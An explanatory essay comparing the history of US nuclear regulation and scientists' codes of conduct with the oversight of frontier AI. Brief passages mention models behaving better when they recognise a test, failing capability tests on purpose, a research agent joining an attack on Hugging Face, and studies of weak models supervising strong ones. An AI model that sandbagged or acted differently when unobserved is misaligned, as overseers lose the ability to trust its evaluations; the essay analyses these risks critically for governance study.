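OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough to resume training. The first commercial reactors in the United States were also judged by an organization with an interest in the outcome, but it was a government agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. For twenty years the commission had to get reactors built and also decide whether they were safe.

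### A regulator that wanted reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed private companies to own reactors, made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these duties proved incompatible within one agency. Commissioners feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union in civilian reactors. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw them in Congress, kept threatening to have the government build power stations if private companies were too slow. In 1955 Willard Libby, a commissioner, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

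In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more fissile material than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's panel of outside experts reported privately that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there safely. In June the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although his staff were still reviewing the application. The Commission refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. On 2 August it voted three to one to grant a conditional permit, which let the group start building but required it to settle the safety questions before running the reactor. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted, though the reactor released very little radioactivity.

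The commissioners cared about safety. But Walker and Wellock explain that safety questions were mostly matters of judgement, while a new reactor was a visible result. Officials found it easier to assume that the safety problems would be solved than that the reactors would be built.

### The WASH-740 study and the liability cap

In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on insurance for reactor accidents, and the Joint Committee wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory examined the question in a study known as WASH-740. They assumed that a large reactor lost its cooling water and that the emergency cooling and the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, both failed. They estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

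The Commission said the chance of this was exceedingly low, around one in a million per reactor per year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) notes that the figure came from a poll of experts, and that the Commission admitted nobody would ever know the exact number. But the public remembered the deaths, and *Time* magazine later judged that WASH-740 had probably turned more people against nuclear power stations than any critic's argument.

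Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, which was more than they offered any other industry but less than 1 percent of the damage estimated in WASH-740. General Electric told the Joint Committee that it would stop work on a power station in Illinois if Congress didn't provide more cover. The Price–Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's total liability at $560 million, or 8 percent of that estimate. Senator Clinton Anderson wanted a limit because he didn't want to give the industry a blank cheque, but he chose the $500 million figure fairly arbitrarily.

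The Act gave victims a fund to claim from even if the utility went bankrupt. But it also removed a useful check, since a company or insurer that had to pay for all the damage would have had a strong reason to judge the risk carefully. Anderson attached amendments that made the Commission publish its outside experts' reports and hold public hearings on reactor applications. The Commission disliked the amendments but accepted them to get the insurance.

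Hatz reports that scholars have looked to nuclear liability law as a template for handling AI catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would give an outside insurer a financial reason to examine an AI company's models. The case for copying the law's cap on liability is weaker, because Congress used the cap to attract reluctant investors, and investors are already willing to fund AI.

### The update that stayed in a drawer

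In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for a new version of WASH-740, a request Wellock calls a major mistake. Reactors had grown, so the new estimates were worse. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts them at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

The Commission hoped that a proper estimate of the probability of an accident would make these numbers less alarming. It hired a consulting firm, but with only a few years of operating data, the firm could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in every 500 years of running a reactor. At that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors could have up to two major accidents a year. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, put the chance per reactor per year between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The Commission's regulatory staff thought both estimates were useless.

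The Commission did not publish the update, and it refused Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska's request to see it. It released the material in 1973, which Wellock attributes to a threat to sue by Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups. WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, credits a freedom of information request from the Union of Concerned Scientists and describes the eight-year delay as a cover-up. The update's existence was never secret, as Wellock points out, but refusing to show it to a senator comes close to a cover-up.

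### The emergency-cooling hearings

Until the mid-1960s the Commission relied on the containment building to protect the public from an accident. Then its advisers realised that the molten core of a large new reactor might break through the building. The public's safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks, but nobody had tested one on a full-size reactor.

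In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long (a real core is twelve feet long). They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break. The model was too unlike a power reactor to prove that the real systems would fail, but the tests showed that the experts' calculations couldn't be trusted to predict what would happen.

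The Commission tried to keep the test results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, because it was under pressure to license plants faster. In June 1971 it rushed out interim rules for emergency cooling. News of the tests got out anyway, and critics demanded that the 11 reactors then in dispute shut down.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had grown out of protests at MIT in 1969, called the interim rules vague and meaningless. The Commission agreed to public hearings, which began in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974), who led the Union's work on the case, report that the hearing board consisted of Commission employees, and that the participants included the Commission's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups with the Union as its technical adviser.

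The Union couldn't run its own reactor experiments, but it could cross-examine the people who had. Some experts from the Commission's own laboratories shared its doubts. Opponents also accused the Commission of silencing a staff witness who disagreed with its position. The hearings lasted 135 days over a year and a half and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. They badly damaged the Commission's reputation. The final rule made only small changes to the interim one, though Walker and Wellock consider them important.

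By then critics were comparing the Commission to a fox guarding a henhouse. Its allies wanted change too. After the oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon sought a separate agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and, he hoped, do it faster. The same reform could therefore appeal to people who wanted stricter regulation and to those who wanted it quicker. President Ford signed it on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies started work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One took over research and development, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over safety.

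### How WASH-1400 multiplied probabilities

The old Commission left the NRC an unfinished study of how likely a serious accident was. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, had directed it since 1972 with a staff of nearly 60 experts. The study, WASH-1400, combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree shows what could happen after something goes wrong, depending on whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree traces the failure of one system back to the parts that could have caused it.

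The example below follows one branch of an event tree. All the numbers are invented.

| Event | Probability | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| A cooling pipe breaks | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Emergency cooling fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Containment fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 per year |

The 1 in 100 for emergency cooling comes from a fault tree. Suppose the cooling fails if it loses electric power or both pumps break down. If each pump fails 3 times in 100, both fail together 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of the time. If the power fails 9 times in 1,000, adding that gives 0.0099, or about 1 in 100. An analyst repeats this for every branch that ends in a release of radioactivity and adds up the results.

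Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. If whatever stops one pump always stops the other, both fail 3 times in 100, and the whole cooling system fails about four times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Such shared causes are common. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lighted candle to look for air leaks and set fire to some cable insulation. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backups.

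In 1973, before he had done much of the work, Rasmussen told the commissioners to expect the familiar estimate of a one in a million chance of a core meltdown per reactor per year. James Ramey, the commissioner most worried about publicity, had said of the estimate of harm, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." The draft that appeared in August 1974 put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 17,000, about sixty times higher than the Commission expected. But it also found that most meltdowns would do much less harm than WASH-740 had suggested. It attributed most of the risk to small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, whereas the Commission had been planning for the sudden break of a large pipe.

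Critics attacked the study from the start. Gruss (1974), in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, reported that the Union and the Sierra Club thought it seriously underestimated the hazards. They objected to its certainty partly because, if each of the three probabilities in the table could be five times too low, their product could be 125 times too low. An analyst can also include only the failures that someone has thought of. Yet the study's summary set its estimates beside the risks of plane crashes and fires, as if both were equally well known. Ramey had proposed this comparison for public relations.

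The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group said it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study's margins of error were certainly too narrow. It still thought the method was worth using. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let the cooling water drain out of a reactor. The instruments didn't make this clear. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut it back to a trickle. About half the core melted. Containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, less than 20 curies escaped. Even so, around 144,000 people left the area over five days.

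The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, just the kind WASH-1400 had identified. The accident also suggests that the study's numbers were too optimistic, though a single unlikely event can't prove that. American power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 500 years by then, so at the study's estimate of 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a meltdown so soon was only about 3 percent.

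The NRC, an independent regulator, had been in charge for four years, so separating regulation from promotion hadn't been enough. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports or passed them on. The NRC set up an office to do that. It also tightened the training and testing of operators, required plans for evacuating everyone within ten miles, and stationed at least two of its inspectors at every site.

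The utilities made changes too. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Teams that include engineers from rival plants visit each station about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

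The companies took INPO seriously because the public would blame all of them for an accident at any one of them. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, captured this in the title of his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Peer pressure also worked better because the NRC could shut plants down. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, which had been criticising the plant for years, then complained to the owner's board of directors, and the top executives left. American reactors ran at less than 60 percent of capacity around 1980 and about 90 percent in the early 2000s. INPO shares the credit for that increase with the NRC and with owners who wanted more electricity from plants they had already paid for.

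AI companies also depend on each other's safety to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's model would bring regulation on them all. But they compete with each other, whereas American utilities mostly had separate territories and lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they trained their operators. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's training runs would learn things worth a great deal of money. AI companies also have no common insurer and no regulator that can shut them down, so an AI version of INPO would start without most of what made INPO effective.

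### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists faced a much larger safety question than a meltdown when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set the air on fire. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse if they are hot enough, and if the reaction released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the fire would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared the two rates and found that the air would always lose energy faster. In a 1946 report, written a year after the first bomb test, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin reached the same conclusion even with assumptions that favoured ignition. They added that the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work would be highly desirable.

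Arthur Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. He said the calculated figure was slightly less. No one has found a document with such a calculation, and Bethe said ignition had been impossible.

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI risk, proposed that AI companies calculate the probability that people lose control of a highly advanced AI, which he called the Compton constant. He hoped that published estimates from several companies would put pressure on governments to agree on safety standards. His own estimate, above 90 percent, drew on his work with three students on how well a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one in four games. They measured the difference in strength with chess's Elo system. When the stronger side led by 400 points, which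 in chess means winning about ten times as often as it loses, the supervisor succeeded about 52 percent of the time in the debate game but only 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other three.

These results are a reason to worry about relying on weak models to supervise strong ones, but they are a poor basis for estimating the probability that people will lose control. Nobody knows how a game of this kind relates to a real company with human staff, or whether a company would depend on this one safeguard. Bethe and Konopinski could work from known laws about how hot gas loses energy, but there are no comparable laws for what an AI system will try to do. A company that published a Compton constant today would be in the same position as the Commission in 1957, when it polled experts and got an estimate of one in a million.

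Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* draws a different lesson from 1942. It praises the physicists for investigating the frightening idea that a bomb might set the air on fire until they had an answer. It calls for the same discipline from Dario Amodei, who warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. This is fair to ask of someone making a prediction. But in 1942 the people who wanted to build the bomb had to satisfy themselves that the air wouldn't burn, and nobody expected Teller to prove that it would. By that example, AI developers bear at least as much of the burden of proof as the people who warn of danger.

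### Who judges AI models?

For the most part, AI developers judge their own models. Before a release, a company tests whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and publishes a summary of the results. The company chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing. Outsiders such as METR and the British government's AI Security Institute also run tests, but usually at the company's invitation. The British institute belongs to the department responsible for growing the country's technology industry, so it has a mild form of the old Commission's conflict of interest.

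Around 1970, engineers were arguing about how often a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency. According to Wellock, General Electric, judging its own reactors, put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Even the lowest of their estimates was about 40 billion times as high as General Electric's. Stephen Hanauer, a Commission adviser, called the company's figure "nonsense", and he could do so because he had seen the calculation and didn't work for the company.

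A safety case would let outsiders examine a developer's reasoning as well as its results. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every step. A developer might claim that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus. It would then have to show that the model failed relevant tests, that the tests were no harder than the real task, and that the model wasn't failing on purpose. A reviewer can challenge any of these steps. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that regulators already require safety cases for building and running nuclear plants. He proposes that companies submit one before a large training run, and says they might eventually need government approval to start the run.

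A safety case can turn into a formality if everyone involved already believes the system is safe. That happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that engineers had treated the aircraft's safety case as paperwork and had missed the danger. The reviewer therefore needs to be free to reject the case. In 2025 Anthropic published an argument that one of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and METR reviewed it. METR broadly agreed, with criticisms, but Anthropic could still have used the model if METR had disagreed.

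The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, since both work on site and see day-to-day operations. But a resident inspector works for a government agency that can fine the plant or shut it down, and the owner can't tell the inspector to leave. Embedded evaluators need the company's permission to be there, and the company can limit what they see or decline to renew their access. It would take a law to give them a right to be there. Even without one, they may find problems that a visitor would miss.

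American states have begun to pass frontier AI laws that mostly concern disclosure. The California law that protects some whistleblowers also requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally, which outsiders can't test. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

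Legislators in Illinois and California have also turned to audits, in which an outsider checks whether a developer is following its own published rules. An audit would catch a company that ignores its safety plan, but not one that follows a bad plan. An auditor hired by the developer would also have a smaller version of the old Commission's conflict of interest, because it would want to keep its client. According to Hatz, some scholars would let private auditors check a company's management and security while a public body tests the models for dangerous abilities. The public body would need to employ people who understand frontier models, but AI companies can pay them far more.

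The European Union's powers are the closest to a nuclear regulator's. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or send independent experts, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market. But these powers mainly concern models that companies sell or offer in Europe, and the research prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for sale.

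### Can anyone calculate the risk from AI?

An engineer who wants to know how often a certain kind of pump fails can look up the records of thousands of pumps. An AI model has no parts with records like these, and its developer replaces the whole model within months, before it has built up much of a record itself. No one can yet read a model's weights well enough to list the ways it might fail. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so using one copy to check another can be like backing up a pump with a second pump that runs off the same cable.

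This is a good reason to distrust any single number for the risk of an AI catastrophe. But the early reactor experts had little data either, which is why their estimates in the 1960s ranged from one in 500 to one in 10 quadrillion. WASH-1400 was useful even though its numbers were unreliable, because listing the possible failures drew attention to small leaks and human error. AI developers can already make such lists. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, they could draw an event tree that starts with an agent getting access to the internet and shows which monitor should detect it, who receives the alert, and whether that person can stop the agent in time. They could test each step separately.

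People testing AI systems can repeat a test far more often than nuclear engineers can test a core meltdown. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, we can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 3/n of the time. So 3,000 tests without a failure would support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and a rate below one in a million would take 3 million tests, which is feasible for a small task. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and some models can tell that they are in a test and behave better. Even a million tests that a model recognises are weak evidence of how it will behave when it thinks nobody is checking.

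Hatz reports a suggestion by other scholars that developers, like nuclear operators, should have to show that certain risks are below a limit set in advance, rather than a regulator having to show that they are too high. This doesn't require precise probabilities. When the evidence is thin, the rule tends to cause delay. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm could be and how much good the model would do in the meantime.

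### Would licensing stifle AI?

People who fear nuclear-style regulation of AI can point to the rising cost of reactors. The owners of Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts applied for a construction permit in 1956, received an operating licence in 1960 and spent about $39 million. The owners of Seabrook in New Hampshire applied in 1973, received their licence in 1990 and spent over $6 billion. Seabrook was bigger, but it cost more than twenty times as much per unit of capacity, before adjusting for inflation. Nuclear power also causes far less air pollution than coal, so each time safety rules prevented a reactor from being built, they may have caused deaths that no regulator counted. Delaying the licence for an AI model that speeds up medical research could do similar unseen harm.

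Regulation only partly explains Seabrook's price. Inflation and interest rates were high, and lawsuits and a dispute with Massachusetts over evacuation plans added years of delay. Utilities across the country had placed their last orders for new plants in 1978, before Three Mile Island, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Easier licensing doesn't necessarily bring orders back. According to EIRP (2026), an American energy think tank, Congress increased the NRC's budget by two-thirds in the early 2000s to handle an expected wave of applications that never came. Congress has since told the NRC to create a licensing process that suits new types of reactor. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, follows that effort through a 2024 law and an executive order from President Trump. A regulator can evidently loosen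 rules that have become too strict, but it may take decades.

Even if regulation doesn't prevent accidents, it can make them less serious. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* argues roughly that regulation isn't worth the trouble, because nuclear accidents happened although states controlled the technology. But those accidents differed greatly in the harm they did. Three Mile Island had a containment building and released very little radioactivity. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment building, and it contaminated large parts of Europe.

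Licensing could also burden AI less than it burdened nuclear power. Belfield proposes licensing only training runs above a compute threshold. He suggested 10²⁶ operations, which American and Chinese policy documents had already used or considered. Only a handful of companies could afford such a run when he wrote, and a review would add little to its cost. But more companies pass the threshold as chips get cheaper, and better methods can produce a dangerous model with less compute. Political support can also disappear, as it did in January 2025, when Trump revoked the executive order that had introduced the American threshold. A year-long review would also be a much heavier burden on AI than on a power station, because the model would be out of date by the time the review ended.

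The old Commission shared the fear that safety rules would hold back a useful technology, so it withheld the updated accident study and the cooling tests, but both became public anyway. Walker and Wellock write that by 1971 support for nuclear power was falling and distrust of the Commission was growing. James Schlesinger became the Commission's chairman that summer. In October he told industry executives that nuclear power needed public confidence as well as a safe product, and that they should no longer expect the Commission to fight their battles.

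## When does a code of conduct bind scientists and companies?

Reactor owners obeyed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because it could shut their plants down. Scientists and AI companies have mostly written their own rules, and the consequences of breaking one depend on the kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | Who adopts it | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath | One person, usually on entering a profession | That person's conscience | Guilt, perhaps the respect of colleagues |
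| Pledge | People or organisations that sign a public promise | Anyone who happens to notice | Embarrassment |
| Professional code | A body that represents the profession | Colleagues, sometimes an employer or funder | Anything from nothing to a lost career |
| Company policy | Executives or directors | The company's own staff | Usually only bad publicity |
| Law | A legislature | Regulators, police and courts | Fines, a lost licence or prison |

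A penalty deters a breach only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance that someone notices the breach, is greater than the gain. If a company would gain $50 million by breaking a rule, and outsiders have a one in two chance of noticing, the penalty has to be more than $100 million. People also keep promises because they believe in them. Such promises can last for decades, as they did in Japan, but they are less reliable once people have to give up a lot to keep them.

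### Japan's vows and principles

The historian of science Tadaaki Kimoto recounts that Japanese scientists developed poison gas and biological weapons, experimented on people and studied atomic bombs during the Second World War. When the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, began its work in 1949, it expressed remorse for their wartime conduct. In 1950 it declared a firm resolve never to do research for the purpose of war (reprinted in Science Council of Japan, 2018). It repeated the vow in 1967, after news came out that the US military had helped the Physical Society of Japan pay for a conference (The Japan Times, 2017).

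The Council's principles for nuclear research had a more lasting effect. In March 1954 members of parliament surprised the scientists by adding money for a reactor to the budget. The *Lucky Dragon* came home with its sick crew the same month. Many physicists feared that American help with a reactor would bring American military secrecy, so in April the Council demanded openness, democracy and independence. Openness meant publishing all the results, democracy meant giving researchers a say and excluding none of them for their opinions, and independence meant that no other country would direct the work.

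The Atomic Energy Basic Act of December 1955 adopted all three principles and limited nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. A government that wanted to build a bomb openly would first have had to persuade parliament to change the law. Other reasons for not building one were probably stronger, including American protection and the public's horror of nuclear weapons. In 2012 parliament added national security to the aims of nuclear safety. The government denied any military purpose, and the Act still limited nuclear energy to peaceful uses.

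Openness was harder to secure. Even when a principle is law, someone has to check whether people follow it. After sodium leaked from the Monju reactor and caught fire in 1995, the operator hid video footage of the damage.

### The return of military money

No such law backed the vows against military research. In 2015 the Defence Ministry began offering grants for basic research that might help it develop future equipment. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the budget grew from ¥300 million in 2015 to ¥11 billion in 2017.

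In March 2017 the Science Council of Japan affirmed its earlier vows in its *Statement on Research for Military Security*. The Council objected to ministry officials overseeing the research while it was under way, and it wanted more money for civilian work that scientists could direct and publish freely. It asked each university to set up its own review of military proposals. The statement had no legal force and set no penalty.

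Universities still took notice. They submitted 58 applications in 2015 and 12 in 2018. Some of the fall came before the statement, and the poor odds may also have discouraged researchers, since the ministry had accepted only nine of the first 109 proposals from all kinds of applicants (阿曽沼, 2015, *防衛省によるデュアルユース技術取り込みのための新たな仕組み「安全保障技術研究推進制度」の創設について*). But the ministry had over thirty times as much money to offer in 2018 as in 2015, so disapproval from colleagues probably kept many researchers away.

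The disapproval didn't last. Universities submitted 123 applications in 2025 and 291 in 2026, and won 60% of the 2026 awards, according to 世界日報's *軍民両用技術の研究盛んに* (2026), a column in a conservative newspaper. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the change to financial pressure and a more dangerous world. The Council had also softened, and now accepts that nobody can completely separate civilian from military technology, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng*, a Vietnamese report based on The Japan Times.

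The government worked to bring this about. In March 2026 it adopted a five-year science plan that aims to have researchers join the Defence Ministry's basic research without hesitation (Mynavi News' *政府投資を倍増 第7期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画を閣議決定* (2026)). In answer to the Council's complaint, the ministry also promises in its guide for applicants not to interfere in the research or restrict publication (防衛装備庁's *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026)).

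The newspaper columnist welcomed the change as a victory for academic freedom. He thought the Council had created an atmosphere in which universities felt unable to take the money, when the choice should have been theirs. This is a reasonable objection to a code that works through disapproval, because a junior researcher may find disapproval as hard to defy as a rule.

The Council has become more dependent on the government. In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga rejected six of its nominees for membership. The dispute led to a 2025 law that turned the Council from a state body into a public corporation on 1 October 2026. The prime minister now appoints its auditors and an evaluation committee (Jiji Press' *Kato Elected Science Council Head on Shift to Public Corporation*). Akira Mori, a member, feared that to secure its budget the Council would have to pay closer attention to the government's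 wishes (Times Higher Education's *Japan science council reforms threaten autonomy, say members*). Six former presidents publicly deplored the law (Japan Press Weekly's *Ex-SCJ presidents call for national academy’s independence and autonomy to be guaranteed*, 2025).

Under the old law, the Council's mission was to contribute to Japan's peaceful reconstruction. That phrase is missing from the new statement of purpose in Japanese Law Translation's *Summary of the Science Council of Japan Bill*. But the Council's general meeting now chooses new members, so a prime minister can no longer reject nominees as Suga did. The reorganisation also came too late to explain the rush for military grants, because the ministry had published its guide for 2026 applicants in March.

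### Rotblat's oath

Joseph Rotblat, who shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash conferences, suggested in his Nobel lecture that scientists take a voluntary oath, like the Hippocratic oath for doctors. He thought it would be especially valuable for young people starting their careers. The American student branch of Pugwash had already written a pledge, whose signers promised not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment.

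One objection is that people disagree about what causes harm. Edward Teller could have signed the students' pledge sincerely, because he thought hydrogen bombs protected people. Researchers also can't foresee every use of their work. Hahn and Strassmann would not have broken any such oath by discovering fission in 1938. And the scientists most willing to swear an oath would probably avoid harmful work without one.

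Medicine is also a poor model, because doctors need a licence to practise, while physicists and programmers don't. A medical board can stop a dangerous doctor from practising by taking away that licence, whatever oath the doctor has sworn.

Rotblat thought the oath would be mainly symbolic and hoped it would make young scientists think about the consequences of their work. A widely sworn oath might also encourage someone already inclined to refuse, by showing that colleagues might refuse too.

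### Asilomar and the power of a grant

Biologists wrote rules that bound their colleagues. By the early 1970s, researchers could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

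In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They matched precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary careful laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories, weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, or both. They agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet.

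In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this scheme. Any institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to follow them and set up a committee to review proposals. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the rules in 1980 when he gave two patients abroad an experimental gene treatment without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of his division.

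The NIH could enforce its guidelines because most of the competing laboratories depended on it for money. Laboratories didn't fall behind by obeying, since their rivals had to obey too. The NIH had no such power over private companies, which followed the guidelines voluntarily.

AI has no funder like the NIH. Investors could in principle make safety rules a condition of funding, but a company that disliked them could look for other investors, and investors, unlike the NIH, want a return.

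### The chemists' code and their treaty

In 2015 chemists from more than twenty countries wrote the Hague Ethical Guidelines, with support from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They asked chemists to use their science for the benefit of people and the environment, to guard against misuse of chemicals and equipment, and to teach students about these risks. No one loses a licence or a grant for breaking the guidelines.

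But chemists must also obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997. It bans chemical weapons, requires member states to make work on them a crime, and lets the Organisation's inspectors visit chemical plants. A chemist who makes nerve gas therefore risks prison, whatever the guidelines require. The guidelines are useful mainly for what inspectors are unlikely to notice, such as a suspicious order for an ordinary chemical or a student who has never heard of the treaty.

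A government that wants chemical weapons may ignore both a code of conduct and a treaty. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and used sarin and chlorine afterwards. The other members took away its voting rights in 2021. That was a mild penalty for killing civilians, but the members had at least established officially what Syria had done. AI researchers have ethical guidelines much like the chemists', but no treaty.

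### AI's principles and pledges

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, invited AI researchers to Asilomar. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of those who voted. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk were among the signers.

The organisers used the same place and name as the biologists, but they had no funder to enforce their principles, which were also too general for anyone to prove a breach. For example, a company can publish some of its safety research, call that cooperation and still rush its next model to market. AI developers have raced one another since then, as several of them admit.

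The Institute's 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons was more specific. Signers promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that kill without human control. The signers included Google DeepMind itself and, as individuals, Hassabis, Musk and Jeff Dean.

In 2026 Google and Musk's company xAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for any lawful use. A signer could argue that this didn't break the pledge, because a general-purpose model isn't a weapon and nobody has shown the Pentagon using one to kill without human control. A critic could answer that supplying the model without an enforceable limit supports whatever the Pentagon does with it. The pledge created no body to settle such a dispute. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner could therefore only appeal to individual signers' consciences, asking how anyone who had signed the pledge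 could stay at the company.

### Google's list of refusals

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after the protest against Project Maven. They ruled out weapons, surveillance that broke international norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose violated international law or human rights.

Only Google could enforce the list. In March 2019 it announced an outside advisory council on AI ethics, but staff objected to one of the members and Google dissolved the council just over a week later. In February 2025 the company deleted the list. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, said there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead in AI. They promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

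The classified Pentagon contract followed fourteen months later. According to Turner, Hassabis still insisted that the company's principles "haven't changed". The broad aims may have survived, but executives withdrew the specific ban on weapons work that employees had won in 2018, and they didn't need the employees' consent to do so. The ban would have been harder to remove if it had been written into a contract with staff instead of posted on the company's website.

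### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was more precise. It set levels of protection for AI models, based on the biosafety levels that grade precautions in laboratories handling dangerous germs. More capable models would need stronger safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model became too capable before the required safeguards were ready.

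The policy did influence what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company applied its next level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. But Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself. Nobody outside the company could make it pause, although its directors could object and its staff could report a breach internally.

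On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise to stop whenever safeguards fell short. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, it promised to publish its safety goals and regular reports on risk. The new version took effect the same day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his ultimatum about military uses, but there is no evidence that either event caused the other.

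Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. Hans Bethe reasoned similarly when he joined the hydrogen bomb project. The argument is plausible, but the old promise mattered most when a rival was close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to go ahead without adequate safeguards. A company with a large lead can pause with fairly little loss and needs a promise less.

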